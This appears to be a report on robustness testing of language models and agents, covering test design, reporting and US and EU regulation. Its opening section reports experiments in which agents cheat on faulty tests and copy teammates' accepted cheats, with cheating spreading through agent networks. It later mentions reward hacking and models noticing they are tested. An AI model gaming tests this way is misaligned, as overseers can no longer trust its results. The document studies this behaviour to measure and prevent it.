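When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

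The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which led 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) to cheat without seeing an example. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, the rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy such cheats, so the models' ranking may depend on the set-up.

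Agents seem to treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to copy it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents can also learn from the example how to pass a test that honest code can't, which may be why rejection gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

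Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any accepted or rejected labels. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted honest ones. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. On the other problem, no other agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, despite the planted cheater. Two problems are too few to establish how often cheating would spread in other work, but testing gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have given little reason to expect it to spread.

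## Choosing which tests to run

Few testers can afford to run every kind of test on every system. A test family is worth its cost to the extent that:

- its variants are valid
- the change occurs in use, or a failure under it would be costly
- it separates the systems under comparison
- it exposes failures that other families miss
- its results predict failures in use

A problem can be worth testing for because it is common or because it does serious harm. Typing errors are worth testing because they are common, even if each does little harm. An agent that deletes files after reading stale data is worth testing for even if this happens once a year. For most products, questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are neither common nor harmful enough to justify a test.

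A realistic test can be useless for choosing between two systems. *Alpha* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, compared a scripted planner with a language model in 75 matched pairs of runs. The script succeeded in 64% of its runs and the language model in 44%. In the 60 pairs with physical faults or no fault, both planners succeeded in the same 33 pairs and failed in the rest. The whole difference came from the 15 pairs in which the fault corrupted the planner's output, where the script always succeeded and the language model always failed. If those faults had made up half of the runs, the gap would have been 50 points instead of 20. The other 60 pairs can still help a buyer decide whether either planner is good enough, since both failed in 45% of them.

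### Do test families overlap?

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether one robustness test can replace another. It altered four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. Each was altered in three ways, by removing necessary information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error, which gave 12 families of alterations. For every pair of families, the study correlated the drops in performance across tasks, after allowing for the model and its result on the unaltered task. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.66, so the families often lowered performance on the same tasks, but none could replace another.

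The true overlap may be smaller. Each model attempted each unaltered task only once, and a single result is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Even if no perturbation had any effect, this method would give correlations of about 0.25 for pass-or-fail tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, because models tend to fail hard tasks in every version.

Golsefid's results on mathematics problems also suggest that the families measure different things. Typing errors lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 72% to 47%, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, while padding did not lower it. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell only from 89% to 85% with typing errors, but to 65% with padding. A tester who ran only one of these families would have been wrong about which model was more fragile under the other.

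Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks, and all ten did worse under perturbation on both, but the models' ranking on one was almost unrelated to their ranking on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score on professional tasks and 28.1% on tasks with many software tools. Chance probably explains some of this, because each benchmark had only 25 tasks and each version was run once. Missing information in the user's request was clearly the most harmful change on the software tasks, while several changes did similar damage on the professional tasks.

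### Do results predict failures in use?

No published study appears to have run robustness tests on a range of systems and then compared the scores with how often each system fails in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent.

Incident reports can't fill this gap, because they seldom record how much people used the system. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or a billion. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore use such reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates. Aviation has the same problem, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's voluntary reporting system warns against using its reports to estimate how often incidents happen overall.

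Some related studies do compare tests with people's experience. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults tried to work out from a written medical scenario what might be wrong and which service they needed. When given the scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than people using whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

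Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did little to predict these results. Simulated patients played by a language model did better than real people. Their scores were only weakly related to real people's scores on choosing a service, and unrelated on naming conditions. The trial used models from 2024 and included no robustness tests. But some of the failures happened because people left out symptoms or ignored correct suggestions, and rewording exam questions would not reveal such failures.

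Simulated customers may also make tests too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on τ-bench and found that the simulated customers inflated agents' success rates.

The best forecasts so far come from replaying real conversations without altering them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. Where a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material, it did so 92% of the time. Prompts chosen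 because they had made earlier models misbehave were little better than chance on those categories, predicting the direction correctly 54% of the time.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model's rates worked about as well overall. The method also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for one form of reward hacking, when the actual figure was 35.2. OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers generally can't see private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that public chat collections still gave useful, though weaker, forecasts.

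An image classifier's performance on altered images is generally a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) shows that selecting the right corruptions improves the prediction. Testers of language models could try a similar approach, using their own records of failures to select tests.

### From hazards to tests

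There is little evidence on which tests predict failures, so it makes sense to start from the system's intended use. Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how a system can fail, why, with what effect, and how anyone would notice. To turn this into a test plan, the tester describes the intended conditions, lists the hazards, chooses a perturbation to test each one, and states the expected result.

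For example, a chatbot that advises patients might be intended for adults in Britain who type about everyday symptoms on their phones. It would recommend one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and wouldn't change prescriptions.

Transcripts are a good source of hazards. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Elsewhere, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in Britain. These and other hazards lead to tests like the following:

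| Hazard | Change to the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient omits a vital symptom | Remove the sudden onset from a description of a severe headache | The chatbot asks how the headache began before advising rest |
| Patients describe the same emergency differently | Reword the message but keep every symptom | The same urgent advice |
| The patient suggests a harmless cause | Add "Could this be stress?" | The same urgent advice |
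| A mild illness becomes serious | Add severe breathlessness to a description of a cold | More urgent advice |
| The patient is abroad | Move the patient from Britain to Australia | The emergency number changes from 999 to 000 |
| The patient is alarmed by something minor | Describe a small, clean cut in a frightened tone | Self-care |
| Medical guidance changes | Replace the guidance that the chatbot consults | Advice that follows the new version |

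Clinicians need to confirm the expected results. The tester should also count overly relaxed advice separately from overly cautious advice, because the first can lead to a death, while the second usually wastes time.

The hazards also determine how to group the results. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a model on 24 mild cases, 24 intermediate cases and 24 with "red-flag" symptoms that need urgent care. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers made them more repeatable, but the model still underestimated the urgency of red-flag cases. A test of consistency alone would have shown only the improvement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found the same weakness in three more recent models. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent on patients' breathing problems, but all three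 sometimes recommended too little care and missed warning signs.

### Nine conditions instead of 81

Real messages often differ in several ways at once. Suppose the tester varies four factors, each with three settings that shouldn't change the advice. As with the four parts of a prompt, testing every combination takes 81 conditions, which means 16,200 runs for 200 items. These nine conditions include every pair of settings and need only 1,800 runs:

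| Condition | Tone | Spelling | Place of the key symptom | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Correct | First | None |
| 2 | Calm | Typing errors | Middle | Work |
| 3 | Calm | Dictation errors | Last | Family |
| 4 | Worried | Correct | Middle | Family |
| 5 | Worried | Typing errors | Last | None |
| 6 | Worried | Dictation errors | First | Work |
| 7 | Irritated | Correct | Last | Work |
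| 8 | Irritated | Typing errors | First | Family |
| 9 | Irritated | Dictation errors | Middle | None |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each condition covers six of them, and nine conditions can cover all 54 exactly once. Software testers call such a set of conditions a covering array, and free programs such as ACTS and PICT generate them for larger problems. The tester can also exclude impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid.

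Pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three or more settings together. The nine conditions include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. A chatbot that fails only when a worried patient makes typing errors and mentions the key symptom first would pass all nine. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a NIST finding that failures in conventional software depend on at most four to six interacting settings, and describes pairwise coverage as insufficient for critical software. Nobody seems to have established a similar limit for language models.

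Even when a condition fails, the cause may be unclear. If condition 5 fails, the cause could be the tone, the errors, the symptom's position or some combination. The tester has to change one setting at a time to find out.

A more severe change isn't always more harmful, so testing only the mildest and most extreme settings could miss the worst one. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 had nearly perfect accuracy when moved to a new place on a map every ten steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies.

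### Sampling and searching

To estimate the failure rate in actual use, the tester can draw messages at random from real use and measure the share that fails. The nine conditions can't provide this estimate because each counts equally, however often it occurs. Detecting rare failures through random sampling takes very large samples. If a failure affects one message in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

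Adaptive search finds failures with fewer runs by using each result to choose the next test. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois applied the idea to prompts in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025).

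In their main experiment, a language model drives a simulated car. Its prompt lists the positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes of the vehicles on the road, and it chooses to merge left, merge right, stay as it is, accelerate or slow down. The researchers freeze the simulation at one moment and run this loop:

1. A search algorithm picks one of nine changes, such as removing the speeds, adding noise to the measurements or shuffling the details.
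2. A program writes five prompts with all the changes chosen so far, and the model picks an action for each.
3. The program scores how undesirable the five actions are.
4. The algorithm receives a reward equal to the rise in the score since the previous change.
5. The algorithm updates its record of which changes have paid off and picks another. At the end of a path, it returns to the unaltered prompt and starts again.

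The possible sequences of changes form a tree. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, mostly explores promising branches but also tries neglected ones.

One of the scores is the normalised entropy of the five actions:

H = −(1/log 5) Σₐ (Cₐ/5) log(Cₐ/5)

Here Cₐ is the number of times the model chose action a. Five identical actions score 0. If the model chooses to accelerate three times and slow down twice after the speeds are removed, the score rises to 0.42. The reward is the increase in score, so it is also 0.42. If adding noise then splits the choices two, two and one, the score rises to 0.66 and the reward is 0.24. Disagreement isn't always dangerous, since two different actions may both be safe. Another score therefore uses the simulator's penalties to direct the search toward crashes.

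The nine changes produce 240 possible prompt settings. Testing them all at 20 moments, with five answers each, requires 24,000 answers. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran smaller searches of about 60 settings and concluded that these were an efficient substitute. Averaged over three small models, 43% to 47% of the settings in the smaller searches produced more than two different actions, compared with 45% to 46% in the full searches, so picking 60 settings at random would have found about as many. Tree search is more useful when failures are rare, but they were common here.

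Search can still expose weaknesses that a fixed test misses. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) optimises how it disguises the words in planning problems and makes even strong planners fail. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to write new questions, concentrating on areas where a model keeps failing.

If a search finds 30 failures in 100 attempts, that 30% depends on where the algorithm searched, so it is not the system's failure rate in real use. The failures may also be unrealistic. The Illinois reward treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely, although the researchers note that a tester could penalise improbable losses. The search also covers only the changes that someone thought to include. A tester who needs both failures and rates can search first, describe the conditions behind each failure, and then use a random sample of real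 use to measure how often those conditions occur and how often they cause failures.

### The test families compared

Most of the evidence in the last column below comes from models older than GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Test family | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost | Do leading models still fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, spelling and format | Whether surface changes affect results | Whether the system uses the relevant facts | Low; programs can make most variants | Yes for typing errors (GPT-5.4); paraphrases usually do less harm |
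| Irrelevant details | Whether the system ignores what doesn't matter | Whether it responds to what does | Medium; people must check relevance | Sometimes; GPT-5.5's average held steady, but some results changed |
| Changed facts | Whether the system follows the facts given | Whether irrelevant details mislead it | Medium; variants need new answers | Little recent evidence; strong older models mostly coped with new numbers |
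| Missing or impossible facts | Whether the system recognises an unanswerable question | Whether it answers ordinary questions well | Medium; people must check that no answer exists | Unclear; o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted impossible premises |
| Tone, speaker and story | Whether presentation changes a decision | Which decision is right, without a rule or expert | High in medicine; low with written rules | Yes; Claude Sonnet 4.6's urgency advice for one headache case varied with gender |
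| Restyled harmful requests | Whether safeguards withstand known styles | Resistance to an attacker who adapts | Medium; needs harmless controls too | Yes, on average across 31 models |
| New data, places and dates | Performance on that new source | Which difference caused a drop | High; people must collect and label data | Yes; leading chatbots sometimes gave outdated facts |
| Repeated attempts at related questions | Whether success is dependable | Whether wording caused a failure | Medium; needs many runs | Occasionally; GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92% when all 16 answers had to be right |
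| Tool faults and faulty information | Whether an agent copes or recovers | How often the faults occur in use | High; needs working tools and full transcripts | Yes; GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost 6% to 16% of their scores in tests by Xu and colleagues |
| Other agents' behaviour | Whether an agent copies misconduct | How far it would spread in other work | High; needs many agents | It varies; gpt-5.6-luna usually copied cheating, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did |

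## What reports should contain and what regulators ask for

Suppose a shop tests a chatbot that decides refund requests under its 30-day rule and publishes the result in one line:

> The refund assistant scored 87.5% on our robustness test.

A buyer can't do much with this. The line omits how the assistant did on the original requests, what the testers changed, and what happened to the customers it failed. The same invented test could support a fuller claim:

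> We tested version 3.2 of the refund assistant on 3 November 2026, with the provider and settings that our customers get. We used 400 past requests and three variants of each: a paraphrase, a version with typing errors in one word in ten, and a version with a new purchase date that reverses the correct decision. Before the test, two staff members answered every variant from the written rule and replaced 60 unclear ones. The assistant decided 91.0% of the original requests correctly. Typing errors lowered this by 6.0 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.2) and new dates by 3.5 points (0.5 to 6.5). Paraphrasing had no clear effect. The assistant decided all four versions correctly for 312 requests (78%). Its lowest score among ten product groups was for gifts described with typing errors, where it got 22 of 40 right. Because we picked out the lowest of ten scores, chance may make it look worse than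 it is. Of the 150 wrong answers to variants, 117 refused a valid refund, 31 approved an invalid one and 2 revealed another customer's address. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or customers who try to deceive the assistant. The results support using it to draft decisions for staff to approve, but not to decide refunds alone.

The full results would go in a table:

| Version | Right | Change in points (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Flip rate when repeated exactly |
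|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | – | – | – | – | 5.0% |
| Paraphrase | 90.0% | −1.0 (−3.4 to +1.4) | 14 | 10 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Typing errors | 85.0% | −6.0 (−9.2 to −2.8) | 34 | 10 | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| New purchase date | 87.5% | −3.5 (−6.5 to −0.5) | 26 | 12 | 9.5% | 5.5% |

The 87.5% in the one-line version is the average of the three variant scores. More than half of the lost accuracy comes from typing errors, so a shop whose customers mostly type on phones should expect something closer to 85%. Paraphrasing a question flipped barely more results than repeating it unchanged. The two revealed addresses barely affect the scores, but they are probably the most important result in the test. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate well, and it could be anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 170.

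Reports on other systems need the same kinds of information:

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| System version, provider, date and settings | The same model can perform differently elsewhere or after an update |
| Each perturbation, with its strength and an example | "Typing errors" can mean one word in ten or one in two |
| How people checked the variants, and how many they rejected | Faulty variants make a system look fragile |
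| Number of attempts at each version | Worst-case scores fall as attempts increase |
| Scores by test family, with intervals | An average can hide one bad family |
| Flips in each direction, and flips on exact repeats | Gains and losses cancel out, and some flips are chance |
| Worst results, with the number of items behind them | Small groups often have extreme scores by luck |
| Severity of the failures | A refused refund and a leaked address both count as one error |
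| Conditions not tested | Readers may otherwise assume that the result covers them |

Official guidance in the United States and Europe covers much of this list, but most of it is voluntary or unfinished.

### NIST AI 800-2

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST expects buyers of AI systems to benefit too. In early December 2026, the news list for the NIST centre that produced the draft showed no final version.

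That centre, which in January was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The centre's newer drafts are also numbered differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, introduces a draft called SP 2400-801, so the final AI 800-2 may appear under another number.

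Three parts of the draft directly concern robustness. The first is about sensitivity to prompts. NIST discusses sensitivity analyses, in which the tester varies a setting to see how much the result depends on it, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt's format. A confidence interval usually applies only to the wording that the tester used. In the ticket-priority test by Sharma and colleagues, Jev's scores varied by 24 points across paraphrases, but the confidence interval for its median score would extend only about 3 points either side if the tickets were independent.

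The second part advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside aggregate statistics. If a report lists which versions of each item the system got right, readers can calculate flips, all-correct scores and results for any group of items. The list can identify items by number instead of quoting the questions, so it doesn't have to reveal the test.

The third part concerns how evaluators describe their results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's centre recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualifying claims so they don't extend a benchmark result beyond its intended scope. The last paragraph of the refund specimen is an example of such a qualified claim.

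### Should reliability be a separate objective?

The draft concentrates on what systems can do, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In their comment, the Princeton University researchers who proposed the twelve measures of agent reliability ask NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability. They want benchmarks that allow repeated runs, altered inputs and simulated faults. They also want reports to give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, as well as the worst outcomes and the spread of severity.

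They also recommend stating, with every claim, whether the system will assist a person or act alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if someone checks its work but far too unreliable to act alone.

The group's results support its request for repeated runs, since accuracy rose much faster than reliability in the models it tested. The cost is harder to justify for every evaluation. The group runs each task five times and wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Messing found that spending money on new items usually makes an average score more precise than spending it on repeats. A cheaper design would run 1,000 items once, then run a random 200 of them four more times. That takes 1,800 runs instead of 5,000 and still measures a flip rate of 9% to within about 4 percentage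 points either way.

NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can't easily tell how many other groups asked for the same thing.

### The international network's advice

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most practical official guide to what a tester should write down. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators. Singapore AISI publishes it as the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*.

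The network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring rules. The provider matters because different providers may run the same model with materially different abilities. One may accept shorter texts than another, or save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Evaluators should therefore start with a few test items and check that the results roughly match published scores. They should also record whether the system's safeguards were on.

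The network also recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the tested system and any judge model for readers to inspect later, and mark which runs were trials and which produced the final result. Evaluators should compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones. If a model's output mentions that it may be facing a test, they should report this and discuss how it could affect the result. The network advises choosing statistics to suit the purpose of the test, with average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

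Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should use different items for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. A robustness tester also has to keep each family on one side of the split, to avoid tuning a prompt on a question and then reporting the score on its paraphrase. The suggested split leaves few items for the final test. With 500 families, a final set of 20% has 100 originals, and an accuracy of 80% would have an interval of about 8 points either side. The network acknowledges that the number of items matters more than the percentage, so a tester with a simple prompt could tune on 50 families and keep 450 for the final test.

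The document has a narrow scope. It excludes:

- adversarial tests of safeguards
- tests of agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft, Rabanser and colleagues, and others
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a system helps people with a task
- assessments that need experts to judge professional work

These exclusions include many of the most harmful failures, such as an agent deleting files or copying a teammate's cheat. The document is also written for evaluators who use existing tests, and doesn't explain how to build new ones or interpret results. A tester who follows it closely would keep good records of a robustness test but would need other guidance to write valid variants.

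### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Typing errors, contradictory messages and broken tools all plausibly fit this description.

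Article 15 addresses attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, which covers corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the system fail. A provider therefore can't meet the whole article by testing only with ordinary typing errors.

The article sets no numerical pass mark. Under Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An average score that leaves out those circumstances would be a poor way to meet this requirement. If typing errors lower a system's score by 6 points, the instructions should include that figure.

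The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The law is the Digital Omnibus on AI, numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 according to Cooley. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes these dates as fixed.

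### The missing standards

Companies will probably look to technical standards to learn what "appropriate" means. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for standards on several of the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the matching requirement unless there is evidence that it doesn't. When StandICT.eu published *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, it was still recruiting experts to help write the accuracy and robustness standards.

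Progress on the standards has been so slow that CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two standards bodies responsible, adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed it up. One of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has since been published, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The site lists the risk management standard and the trustworthiness series as still under development.

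Plans for the robustness standard seem to be changing. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, lists a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, dated January 2027. But work also began on 4 August 2026 on a separate part for each. The entries don't explain how the three documents relate. Even if the combined draft appears on time, the standards bodies will have eleven months to collect comments, revise it and publish a final version before the first Article 15 deadline.

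In the meantime, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guide to robustness. It isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop. The finished standards may not settle everything. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as a general document, not specific to any sector. A document that applies equally to hiring software and X-ray readers is unlikely to specify how many points typing errors may lower a system's score.

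### What the Commission can test now

Different rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and agents. Providers of the most capable ones can follow a code of practice written by independent experts whom the Commission appointed. The code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's web version.

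Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires model evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test itself, which a wrong answer key or too few items would undermine. External validity means the result carries over from the test to real conditions. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get consistent results, which requires a frozen set of variants and a record of the system's version and settings.

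These qualities can conflict. A tester who wants reproducible results may prefer a simulated customer with a fixed script, but real customers don't follow one. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same three aims and a fourth, portability, meaning that other organisations can easily run the evaluation. They noted that the EU had made such evaluations mandatory before any standards for their quality existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) turns the three aims into practices for designing, running and documenting a test, drawing on fields such as psychology and economics.

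Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Article 92 of the Act allows this when a provider's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the source code or to the model through the provider's programming interface. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission.

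For now, the Commission can test the model inside a recruitment tool, but the tool's maker has no duty under Article 15 to show that the tool is robust. Most failures described in this field depend on the finished product, including its instructions, tools and users, so tests of the model alone can miss them.

### Publishing a test without spoiling it

Reproducibility also conflicts with keeping test items secret. If a tester publishes every variant, developers may train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. A system could then do well on the published typing errors and paraphrases without becoming more robust to others. But readers need to see the variants to check whether any of them changed the correct answer. Other researchers found errors in τ-bench's airline tasks, which they couldn't have done if the tasks had been secret.

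One compromise is to publish part of the test, as Google DeepMind did with *Humanity's First Exam*. The tester should choose whole families at random for release, because training on one paraphrase largely exposes a system to the others. Readers can then check the quality of the public families and reasonably assume that the secret ones are similar. A system that does much better on the public part may have trained on it. But this comparison only detects large effects. With 500 public and 500 secret items and an accuracy of about 80%, a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance.

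Another option is to replace the items regularly and publish the old ones. Outsiders can then check every test eventually, and training on retired items helps only if the new ones resemble them. But scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. If a system's score rises from 80% to 84%, the system may have improved or the new items may be easier. Running an unchanged open model on both editions helps to tell which. If that model also gains 4 points, the system probably hasn't improved. Writing and checking new families every few months is also expensive, and testers may be tempted to check them less carefully.

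The third option is to sequester the data, so that an independent body keeps it and runs the tests. NIST began such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Under NIST's (2026) road map, organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models and publishes each one's scores with measures of uncertainty. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its own problem, and no developer can train on the test data.

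AITE is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST (2026) describes the tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks. Keeping the data secret also does not make a test measure robustness. That would require a data provider to submit variants along with the originals, or the same kind of data from several places.

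Scores leak some information about test items even when the items are secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system, all with a true accuracy of 80%, to a test with 500 items, and publicises only the best score. If the versions make independent errors, the best score will be above 83% on average. Limiting submissions reduces this problem, as does publishing all results.

A sequestered test still requires readers to trust whoever runs it. The tester can earn some of that trust by publishing the rules for making variants, a few examples, the share of variants that checkers rejected and the anonymous item-level results. An outside expert could inspect a random sample of the secret families under a confidentiality agreement. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the frozen set, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes an item. Sequestered data with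 these safeguards looks like the best choice for a test that a regulator will use repeatedly. For research, where other people need to find mistakes and build on the work, publishing part of the test and retiring the rest over time is probably better.

### Pass marks or profiles?

A regulator can set a pass mark for robustness, such as 90% accuracy under typing errors. Or it can ask for a profile that gives the results for each test family, and leave the decision to someone who knows the intended use.

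With a pass mark, developers know the requirement in advance, small companies face the same rule as large ones, and regulators don't have to argue about each result. Other industries use pass marks for dangerous equipment. Researchers at Princeton University note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure, and they suggest a similar approach for AI. A profile sets no minimum, so a developer could disclose a serious weakness and still sell the system.

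How much a pass mark means depends on the test. A score of 90% is easy to reach if one word in fifty is misspelled and hard if half are. Developers will also train for the changes in the test and may neglect others. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, that helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This suits Article 15, which calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness for each purpose, but makes products harder to compare.

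Chance can also decide whether a system near the pass mark passes. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on 400 items. A system with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 12% chance of passing, and if its developer can try five times with new items, the chance of at least one pass is about 48%. A regulator can prevent most lucky passes by requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 90%, which takes at least 371 right answers. But a system with a true accuracy of 92%, which should pass, would then fail about two times in three. Under the same rule with 2,000 items, it would pass about nine times in ten. The stricter rule therefore favours developers who can afford larger tests.

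Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist separates requirements that are better suited to a yes-or-no check from those that require judgement about the context. An assessor can simply check whether a company has evidence from cybersecurity tests, but needs to know the context to judge whether its accuracy thresholds suit the intended use or its robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios.

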